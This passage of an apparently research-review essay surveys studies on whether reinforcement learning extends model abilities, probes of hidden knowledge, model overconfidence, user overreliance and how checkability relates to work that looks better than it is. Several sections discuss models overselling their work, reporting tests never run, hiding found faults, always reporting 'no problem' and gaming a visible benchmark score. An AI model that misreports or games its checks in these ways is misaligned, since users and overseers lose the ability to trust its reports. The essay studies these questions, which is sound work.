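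Another objection concerns the interpretation of the curves rather than their accuracy. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that training usually gives a model about eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on fewer kinds of solution, which can make it worse at other problems. In their run, going from five passes through the training problems to twenty raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

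That decline hid some new ability. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it stopped solving a larger number. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that the losses occur because training can commit a model to a wrong approach before it has found a rare right one. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts will all fail about two times in three.

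### Training that does extend reach

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of a new ability. They adapted puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots, and rewrote them in a programming language of their own, so no model could have seen the solutions. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved nothing in 128 attempts per puzzle. Ordinary pass-or-fail training did not help, because no attempt earned a reward.

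The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to pass-or-fail marking. For roughly 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Success then rose abruptly, and the finished model solved the whole family of puzzles. The puzzles are artificial, and the model had already been through post-training when the experiment began. In separate tests of whether such skills carry over, models still did badly on problems that needed a qualitatively new approach. Even so, better use of solutions the model was already producing does not easily explain a rise from 0% at 128 attempts to 100%.

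Scale does not seem to remove the limit. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR directly to a trillion-parameter base model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the two phases "discovery" and "sharpening", but still describe what the model learned from text prediction as a "rigid upper bound".

The order of training may matter too. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a small model from scratch and found that reinforcement learning applied straight to the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school-level mathematics. When supervised tuning came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They attribute this narrowing to the supervised tuning. That cannot be the only cause, since Yue's mathematics models had skipped supervised tuning and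 the base models still overtook them. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few for a base model to catch up.

For agents, the results are the opposite of those for mathematics. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, 2026) reports that on tool-use tasks, the trained agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found the trained agent ahead throughout. Yet Zhai attributes the gain to a shift among strategies the base model already had, mainly in how the agent used information it had retrieved.

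Training can make a practically impossible long task achievable without teaching the model any new kind of step. Suppose a job has ten steps and a model gets each right half the time. It finishes the job about once in a thousand attempts, and the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is only 9%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model finishes the job 35% of the time, and at least one of a hundred attempts will almost certainly succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR extends what models can do in this way.

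### Where the dispute stands

Whether RLVR teaches new abilities was still debated in October 2026, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the question has no single answer, because the effect of training depends on what the model can do beforehand.

Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. The models learned both almost perfectly, but never produced a correct solution to held-out problems that combined them. Qu then showed some copies a few worked combinations and gave every copy the same reinforcement learning. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, before and after it:

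| Worked combinations seen first | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

Training had no effect when the model never succeeded, because there was nothing to reward. It considerably extended what the model could do when the model succeeded a few times, and mostly made the model more reliable when it succeeded often. Google's Gemma 3 improved without any worked examples of combinations, apparently because it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems by chance.

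This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can combine skills a model has learned separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it did so only after supervised examples had introduced the idea of combining them. The difference could depend on whether the model occasionally succeeds during training. However, Qu's tasks are toy problems, and nobody has shown that the same boundaries hold for a large model doing office work.

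Whether a model succeeds rarely or never matters for the gap between demonstrations and sustained use. A model that gets a task right once in twenty attempts still has a capability shortfall, because nobody can rely on it, but training with a better reward can reinforce those rare successes. If the model never succeeds, rewarding only the finished result leaves nothing to reinforce, and developers need partial credit, worked examples or a stronger model. The same reasoning ought to apply to candour. If a model sometimes admits that a job is unfinished, training can make the admission more or less common. However, these experiments counted right answers and did not measure whether models reported honestly on their work.

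### Facts that a model can rank but not produce

Sampling a model even a thousand times shows only its outputs. To study what happens inside it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict something, such as whether an answer is right. In 2024, Hadas Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers a model had generated. This showed that the activations held useful information about correctness, but not that the model knew the fact in question, since recognising a doubtful answer is easier than knowing the right one.

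*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test. It pairs each right answer to a question with each wrong one and measures the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The score can be external, such as the probability that the model writes the answer, or it can come from a probe of the model's internal activations. If the probe ranks answers better than every external measure tested, the difference counts as hidden knowledge.

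One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2's probability of writing each answer ranked three of the eight pairs correctly and strongly favoured BMW. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true, it ranked five correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

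The full study covered about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. In Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, the probe found 40% more knowledge on average than the best outside measure. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it in 1,000 attempts.

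A model that never writes "Volvo Buses" is failing to retrieve the name, which is not much like bluffing. Penalizing wrong answers might teach it to abstain, but would not by itself get it to produce the name. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. So for a user, most of this hidden knowledge amounts to a capability shortfall. All three models had been post-trained, so the study cannot show whether tuning hid the facts or text prediction had never made them easy to retrieve.

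### Doubt that does not reach the answer

Hidden doubt bears more directly on learned performativity than hidden facts do, because a model could express doubt without knowing the right answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a forecasting model's stated probabilities with those from a probe. Forecasts the model gave a 93% chance came true 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% came true 44% of the time. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes did better than stated confidence in all three domains it tested. The signal was usually clearest in the middle layers, and calibration often got worse in the last layers.

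If a probe is better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, that is only weak evidence that the model has doubts it does not state. Researchers train the probe on answers they have already marked, so it learns how often the model is wrong. Anyone with the same marks could correct the stated figures without looking inside the network, for example by reading "93%" as 70%. The evidence is stronger when the probe separates right answers from wrong ones that the model states with equal confidence.

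To show that a model knows whether its answer is right, a probe of its activations also has to detect more than the difficulty of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in a model's reasoning, activations added little predictive power beyond a measure of difficulty when the probe compared different questions, though they could still help tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Simple features of the wording seem a less serious problem. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), word choice and length predicted little better than chance whether a model would change its answer.

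If a probe that passes these checks detects doubt when the model answers confidently, that supports the incentive explanation, because a better reward could teach the model to express the doubt. If the probe finds no doubt, a capability shortfall is more likely, because no reward can make a model report a problem its network does not represent. The second result is harder to establish because a simple probe can miss information that a better one would find, or be applied to the wrong layer.

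The first result also has a weakness, because a probe can find information that the model cannot use. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) examined models whose reasoning contained a corrupted step. Their activations clearly registered the corruption, but the part of the network that produced the answer did not use that signal. The models' stated confidence worked as a crude check on whether the answer looked plausible. This could happen without a reward for sounding sure. The network may never have learned to connect that signal to its output, although a different reward might teach it to.

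Models' behaviour can show that they are able to act on at least some of their doubt. Models abstained more on SimpleQA when the question stated a penalty for errors, and some agents admitted faults when asked. To test whether training affects this behaviour, researchers could run the same probe on a base model and its tuned version. If the probe detected the same doubt in both but only the base model expressed it, that would show the doubt was usable before tuning, and post-training would be the likely reason the tuned model did not express it.

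## How uniform fluency hides the limits of competence

Customers cannot probe a chatbot's network for signs of uncertainty, so they have to decide whether to trust an answer from its wording and from what they can check themselves. The two causes of the gap combine here, because the model's capability determines which answers are wrong and its training influences whether the wording gives any warning.

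### One hundred tasks in the same tone

A simple model of the harm from one task is

expected loss = chance of an error × chance that nobody notices it × cost of an unnoticed error

Suppose a company gives a tool 100 tasks, and the tool gets 95% of the 70 easy ones right and 40% of the 30 hard ones. It delivers everything in the same assured tone, so the staff have no reason to single out any task for checking, and they check none. On average, the tool makes 3.5 mistakes on the easy tasks and 18 on the hard ones, and nobody notices any of them. A demonstration built from easy tasks would have shown 95% success, but the tool succeeds on 78.5% of the company's actual work.

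The table compares two improvements. In the first, the tool flags the hard tasks as doubtful, and staff check them and catch every mistake. In the second, the tool's accuracy on hard tasks rises to 70%.

| Change | Tasks the tool gets right | Tasks to check | Unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 0 | 21.5 |
| Flags on hard tasks | 78.5 | 30 | 3.5 |
| Better accuracy on hard tasks | 87.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
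| Both | 87.5 | 30 | 3.5 |

The share of the problem that each cause explains depends on which change comes first. Adding flags to the original tool removes 18 of the 21.5 unnoticed errors, and raising its accuracy afterwards removes none, because the staff by then catch every mistake on the hard tasks. If accuracy improves first, that removes nine errors and the flags then remove another nine. In the first order, the missing flags account for 84% of the unnoticed errors and the missing ability for none. In the second, each accounts for 42%.

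The shares also depend on what the company counts and on its mix of tasks. If it counts tasks the tool completes correctly, only ability matters. If it counts money, it has to include the cost of the 30 checks staff do to catch 18 mistakes. Leaving aside the cost of repairs, flags save money only if an unnoticed mistake costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a check. With 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, the same tool's flags would remove 57% of the unnoticed mistakes instead of 84%.

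### Whether people can find the boundary themselves

Users could manage without flags if they could tell which tasks were beyond the tool, and they do try to. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations about other questions after seeing a model get something right or wrong. These generalisations were predictable, but they did not match the models' actual performance well. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models could even do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. Someone who needs 90% reliability and has watched a tool succeed on the easy tasks above might give it the hard ones too.

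In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a range of tasks in which people could safely rely on a model. They tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and BLOOM, an open scientific project. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography and science questions, and jobs such as reformatting text, each worded in 15 ways. The researchers sorted the replies into right, wrong and avoidant, counting refusals and text that was not an answer as avoidant.

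Models made more mistakes on tasks people expected to be hard, so a user's sense of difficulty helps predict where they will fail. But they also failed on tasks people thought were easy. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved over its predecessor mainly on medium and hard tasks.

The newer, tuned models gave more right answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions, and wrong answers replaced much of that avoidance. By GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared. The models also did not reliably avoid more questions as the questions got harder, so their avoidance was not a useful warning.

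The study's participants often accepted wrong answers when judging the outputs, even on questions they could recognise as difficult. Futurism put their rate of misjudgement at 10% to 40%. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were nearly safe from such errors, because anyone can check those quickly. Most participants were not experts, so a specialist might do better in their own field.

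These results are dated, since the newest model tested was an early GPT-4 and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length. Developers have since shown that a model can decline to answer most of the questions it doesn't know the answer to. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes a "hallucination rate" that uses a ratio from the 2024 study, wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. In April 2026, it listed Grok 4.20 as the best on this measure, at 17%, meaning the model declined or admitted ignorance on about 83% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the same test.

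### How much of a model's doubt reaches the reader

Even if a model doesn't decline, its wording could tell the user how far to trust it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's uncertainty gets through. They showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Then they compared these estimates with the model's own token probabilities, which the participants could not see. The figures are AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

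| Model | Model's probabilities | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities were a fair amount better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, while readers' judgments beat chance by less than half as much. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered.

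In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure", but they trusted it more when the explanation was longer, even though the extra text did not help them spot wrong answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence that stated only the answer and the level of certainty, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

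The researchers then kept only the responses whose stated certainty matched the model's probabilities. On that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. So the models' probabilities contained usable warnings that their ordinary explanations left out. But this doesn't show that training caused the omission. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers picked the model's most likely answer and then asked it to explain that answer, which encourages a one-sided explanation however the model was trained.

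Better warnings did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice tests, participants also gave their own answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. They mostly lacked the knowledge to use a warning well. Flags reduce the loss in the 100-task example only because the company has staff who can check the work.

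An AI tool can mislead people without claiming certainty, because they tend to rely on an answer that comes with no warning. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time, both when the reply opened with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's" and when it opened with a plain "It's". When the opening was hedged, they relied on it about 10% of the time.

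Checking is also less dependable than the example assumed. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals judge GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a critical-thinking test. In seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so an attentive reader could have noticed the mismatch. Participants had an estimated 25% chance of rejecting a wrong answer when it was short, 54% when it was medium-length and 31% when it was long. With so few questions, the apparent advantage of medium length is uncertain, but the low detection rates are harder to dismiss because judging the answers was the participants' whole task. If the staff in the 100-task example caught only half the mistakes in the flagged work, 12.5 errors would get through, as many as with the more accurate tool and no flags.

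### Models that misjudge their own chances

The example also assumed that the tool flags the right tasks, which it can do only if it can predict where it will fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in Anthropic's Claude family, where overconfidence fell as capability rose.

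In a second test, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row. A success earned a dollar, a failure cost a dollar, and the model had an even chance of being able to do each job. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. All the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success. This suggests the optimism was more than a show for the user, since the models acted on it and lost money. Rewarding candour would not be enough to fix this, because a model that candidly reports a bad estimate still misleads people.

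On longer tasks, several Claude models became more overconfident as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others, although Yoon and colleagues had found them better calibrated on factual questions.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer agents on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. After an agent had written a fix, another agent running on the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct:

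| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Some of this difference may come from flaws in the benchmark, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If every broken task had rejected working code, Codex's true success rate would be 65%, not far below its own estimate, but Gemini's estimate would still be 25 points too high. That assumption is extreme, because weak tests also pass bad code.

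Seeing the finished code did not help the three models predict whether it would work. All three did slightly better with only the task description and the existing code, though the differences were within chance. Polished work seems to reassure AI reviewers much as it reassures people. In one case, an agent that had not seen the fix gave it a 45% chance of success because it had spotted the main difficulty. Another agent saw the plausible-looking fix and gave it 82%, but the fix failed.

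Asking the reviewer to look for bugs worked better, cutting the share of failed fixes rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for good and bad fixes, so it was no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered theirs more for bad fixes, though the difference was not statistically clear. If that difference holds up, those models could find some faults that they did not look for in an ordinary review.

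Flags are much less useful when a tool predicts its own errors poorly. Suppose the tool in the 100-task example flags 60% of the hard tasks and, by mistake, 20% of the easy ones. The staff would check 32 tasks, about as many as before, but would miss ten errors instead of 3.5. Capability therefore affects both the number of errors and how many of them a tool can flag.

### What text prediction contributes

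Pre-training alone may explain the assured tone. Almost every sentence in the training data helps teach a model grammar and style, whereas a particular fact may appear only once. A base model can therefore write a smooth paragraph about a person it has hardly any information on. Readers expect people to hesitate or become vague when they are out of their depth, but predicting text doesn't require a model to do either. Much of the training text, such as encyclopaedias and manuals, is also written in plain statements, which readers take as confident.

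The 2024 study of 32 models supports this objection, because it found that scale alone made models more likely to answer. Among models with no tuning, larger ones gave considerably more wrong answers than smaller ones, and a smaller share of their failures came from avoiding the question.

But tuning had a separate effect. In nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models that differed only in tuning, the tuned models avoided far fewer questions and were wrong much more often. The untuned models had often "avoided" a question by producing text that didn't answer it, which warned the user even though it wasn't an admission of ignorance. The tuned BLOOM models had received only supervised tuning on many tasks, with no human feedback, so learning to supply an answer in the expected form can be enough to remove this warning.

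RLHF seems to affect the wording too. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues asked several versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 to indicate how certain they were. The base models and a GPT-3 version with supervised tuning used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF versions did the opposite. The researchers also scored sample phrases with a public reward model, which gave plain statements 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. This fits the human raters' preferences described earlier, though this reward model scored plain statements highest. A model tuned to raise that score would learn to drop its hedges rather than express more certainty, and so end up with the uniform tone in the example.

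The base model hedged more, but these counts do not show that its hedges fell on its wrong answers, so it may be no better a guide. Even tuned models use such phrases inconsistently. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured how often seven tuned models were right when they used a phrase such as "fairly certain". The phrases were a reasonable guide on new questions from the same dataset, but on other datasets the average calibration error roughly doubled, from 8% to 18%. A user who learns what "fairly certain" means on medical questions may be misled by it on legal ones.

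Most likely, text prediction makes a model fluent regardless of its competence, while post-training determines how often it answers questions beyond that competence and how often it adds a caution. Post-training can also make a model more cautious. Some of the tuned models in the 2024 study gave "I don't know" responses where their predecessors had produced irrelevant text, but too rarely to offset the general fall in avoidance.

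### What months of use do to checking

After a model has been confidently wrong, people can have trouble using its wording to decide when to rely on it, even once that wording becomes accurate. In another experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants played 50 rounds of a trivia game, deciding each time whether to rely on the model and then finding out whether they had decided correctly. In five of the first twenty rounds, one group saw confident wrong answers and another saw hedged right answers. After those twenty rounds, both groups got wording that matched the truth. The group that had seen needless hedges made the correct decision in 98% of the later rounds, compared with 86% for the group that had seen false confidence. Each group had only 25 people. Learning at work is probably slower, because few users find out after every answer whether they were right to rely on it.

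Using AI can also change how people judge themselves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant on reasoning puzzles. Faulty advice made them less accurate than people without AI, but consulting the assistant made them more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people are paid for accuracy. A tool that rarely declines to answer may therefore make its users less willing to admit they don't know.

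People's working habits affect how many of a model's errors they catch. One laboratory study, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), planted plausible errors in a model's replies. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the 77 participants answered quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. Those who accepted more errors tended not to read the task properly and to paste in whole paragraphs, and some accepted false information after hesitating over it. Teaching people where a model tends to fail may help. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) found that such teaching improved users' ability to anticipate errors, but did not show that it made person and model more accurate together.

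People may also feel less need to check a better tool's work. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people might stop checking facts altogether once AI is right often enough. Suppose staff at the company in the example distrusted the original tool and checked a random half of its work. They would miss about 10.8 of its 21.5 errors. If they then trusted the more accurate tool enough to stop checking, they would miss all 12.5 of its errors, more than they missed with the original.

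## Whether the gap follows how checkable the work is

Staff can check some of a tool's work in seconds and some of it hardly at all, which gives a way to test the two explanations. If training rewards looking good, work should look better than it is mainly in fields where graders could not check it, because a convincing failure was rewarded as highly as a success only in those fields. If capability is thin, the tool should do badly on hard, unusual problems and well on easy jobs, whether or not anyone can check the results.

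Models have solved major open problems in mathematics, where work is easier to check, while Greenblatt found them most misleading on research that was hard to check. This pattern seems to favour the explanation that training rewards looking good, but thin capability would produce much of it too, because work that is easy to check also has other advantages for models.

### What else comes with easy checking

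Fields where work can be checked automatically get more training, and that training is better aimed. SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell practice environments for reinforcement learning. Some clone websites such as DoorDash's for agents to practice on, often for about $20,000 a site, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these clones. An environment for choosing research projects is much harder to build, because it may take years to learn whether a choice was good. A model will therefore tend to be more capable in checkable fields even if its training did not reward looking good.

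Easy checking also helps after training. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of ten. If a program can recognise a correct proof, the user can run twenty attempts and will get one about 88% of the time. Without the program, a user of the same model takes the first attempt, which is right 10% of the time, and may not know whether it is right.

Comparing tasks of equal difficulty would remove the effect of extra practice, provided that "equal" means the model succeeds equally often. (Two jobs that are equally hard for people may have had very different amounts of training.) The sharper question is then whether the model's bad work is also oversold, meaning that it looks better than it is. Unfortunately, bad work looks better wherever checking is hard, whoever produced it. In this example a tool gets 60 of 100 tasks right in each of two fields, and reviewers catch 90% of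 the bad work in one field but only 30% in the other:

| Field | Right | Wrong but accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Hard to check | 60 | 28 | 88 |

The tool seems far better in the second field, even though it is equally accurate in both and the example includes no training on approval. A count of unnoticed errors therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The evidence has to come from the model's own behavior, such as reporting a test it never ran or leaving out a fault it found. Ideally, researchers would compare the model with a copy trained with better graders.

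### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal mathematics is about as checkable as work gets. In the proof assistant Lean, the user writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and established results. Confident wording therefore can't make up for a faulty step. The program does not check whether the formal theorem expresses what mathematicians meant by the original problem, so a person still has to compare the two.

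On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of results from an internal model. The release comprised 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026), so it produced results worth releasing on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI systems rank highest.

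These results rule out the simplest version of the capability explanation, in which models solve common problems and fail on rare, difficult ones. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the model could not have learned the answers from its training text. The results are still consistent with a version in which models are highly capable where they have had a lot of precisely graded practice and much less capable elsewhere. This is close to Ruthenis's picture of scattered competence.

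The success rate also shows how much the filter contributes. A tool that succeeded on one task in eleven would be a nuisance in most offices, but in mathematics the failures waste little more than computing time if a person or program can discard them before they reach a reader.

Checking was weaker for the proofs that Lean had not fully verified. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts the same day. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, which is low for research on open problems, but the figure covers only mistakes found immediately. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics.

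The release could also serve as a rough test of overselling. One model wrote about problems in one subject, and some of its proofs had passed an exact check while others relied on readers to check them. Experts could go through a random sample of the unchecked papers, count the errors, and see whether any doubt was stated at those points. The checked and unchecked groups are much closer to each other than mathematics is to, say, marketing, though the problems that are easiest to write in Lean may also be the easiest to solve.

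### The work OpenAI's researchers delegate

Software is less exact than Lean, as the maintainers showed when they rejected half of the code that passed tests, and software jobs vary widely in how easy they are to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how well agents do tasks from the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates for 1 August to 18 October that agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

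Checkability does not explain this difference well. If it mattered most, serving code should score higher than monitoring. Serving code is among the easier kinds of work to verify, because engineers can run it, time it and compare its output with the old system's. In monitoring, engineers can investigate an alarm that an agent raises, but they may not notice for days that it missed a fault.

Difficulty is a more natural explanation. Monitoring mostly involves looking at charts and logs repeatedly, and each look is a short task. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system, where one mistake can spoil the result, so the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. Coding has also had as much automatically marked training as almost any field, yet the agents still failed three times in four. This suggests that plenty of practice in a broad field does not make a model reliable at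 every job within it.

The 79% may also partly reflect work that only looks successful. If 90 of every 100 checks concern a healthy run, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 90 times but misses every problem. OpenAI's estimate might count those 90 reports as successes, depending on its method. The Rundown AI noted that an earlier set of OpenAI's success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could greatly affect the reported rate. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and the other 40 are uncertain, the chart shows a success rate of 67%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Uncertain cases are probably most common in hard-to-check work, where the two explanations differ most.

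OpenAI's trend has a similar weakness. The estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated. People who have learned what an agent does well will give it more of those tasks, and its success rate will rise even if the agent stays the same. This would help users, and it is one way sustained use can shrink the gap without a new model.

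In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses benchmark results to estimate how long a task OpenAI's models should be able to finish with 80% reliability. The estimate is 33 times as long as the figure in OpenAI's internal data. For Google, the ratio is 41. Naam's explanation is that benchmark builders pick clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark each one as a success or a failure, whereas real work is messy.

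Ratios that large are hard to dismiss, but they don't isolate the effect of checkability. Naam converted a general index of benchmark scores into task lengths rather than measuring the lengths directly. Real jobs also have vaguer goals and more missing context, and some may be impossible but would still count as failures by the agent. Even a capable, honest agent would score badly on those jobs.

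### Research with a score and research without one

Anthropic has tested models on two parts of AI safety research, one with a clear score and one without. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had Claude agents look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. Each failure had a benchmark, so an agent could propose a method, try it, read the score and propose another. The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures without harming the models' general ability. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, but their methods did worse. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the researchers closed 20%.

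An agent that can see its score might learn to do well on the benchmark without fixing the failure. The researchers therefore tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not seen, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods still worked, which is good evidence that they fix the failure. It also suggests that strong optimisation against a score can produce real improvements if the score is a decent measure. The comparison with people is weaker evidence, because the agents improved their methods through repeated testing and eight hours leaves a person little time for that.

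An earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had a similar result. It gave agents the open problem of training a strong model using supervision only from a weaker one. A score of 1 meant matching a model trained on the correct answers. Anthropic reports that the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The researchers could score the attempts because they had the correct answers.

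There is no such score for deciding which project deserves the effort. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals, then asked researchers to rate them from 1 to 5 and state their confidence. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose ratings differed by at least two points and whose raters reported strong confidence.

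The ratings give an idea of how hard this work is to check. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other on 53% of comparisons. After discussion, on judgments they felt sure about, they agreed on 68%. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two experts make independent mistakes, each picking the better one with probability r, they agree with probability

a = r² + (1 − r)²

Agreement of 53% then implies that a single expert is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% implies 80%. Real experts share some assumptions, so these figures are probably too high. A developer who trained a model on quick expert opinions about proposals would be using a reward that was wrong at least a third of the time.

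Baig and colleagues estimate that humans agree with the labels on 77% of the final 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. The researchers think future models could close the gap.

The test is small enough that pure guessing would score around 60% about 4% of the time, and if ten models guessed independently, the best of them would do that well about one time in three. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have little skill at this or a fair amount. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* objected that neither side had made a proper effort. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable used few tokens and could not search the web.

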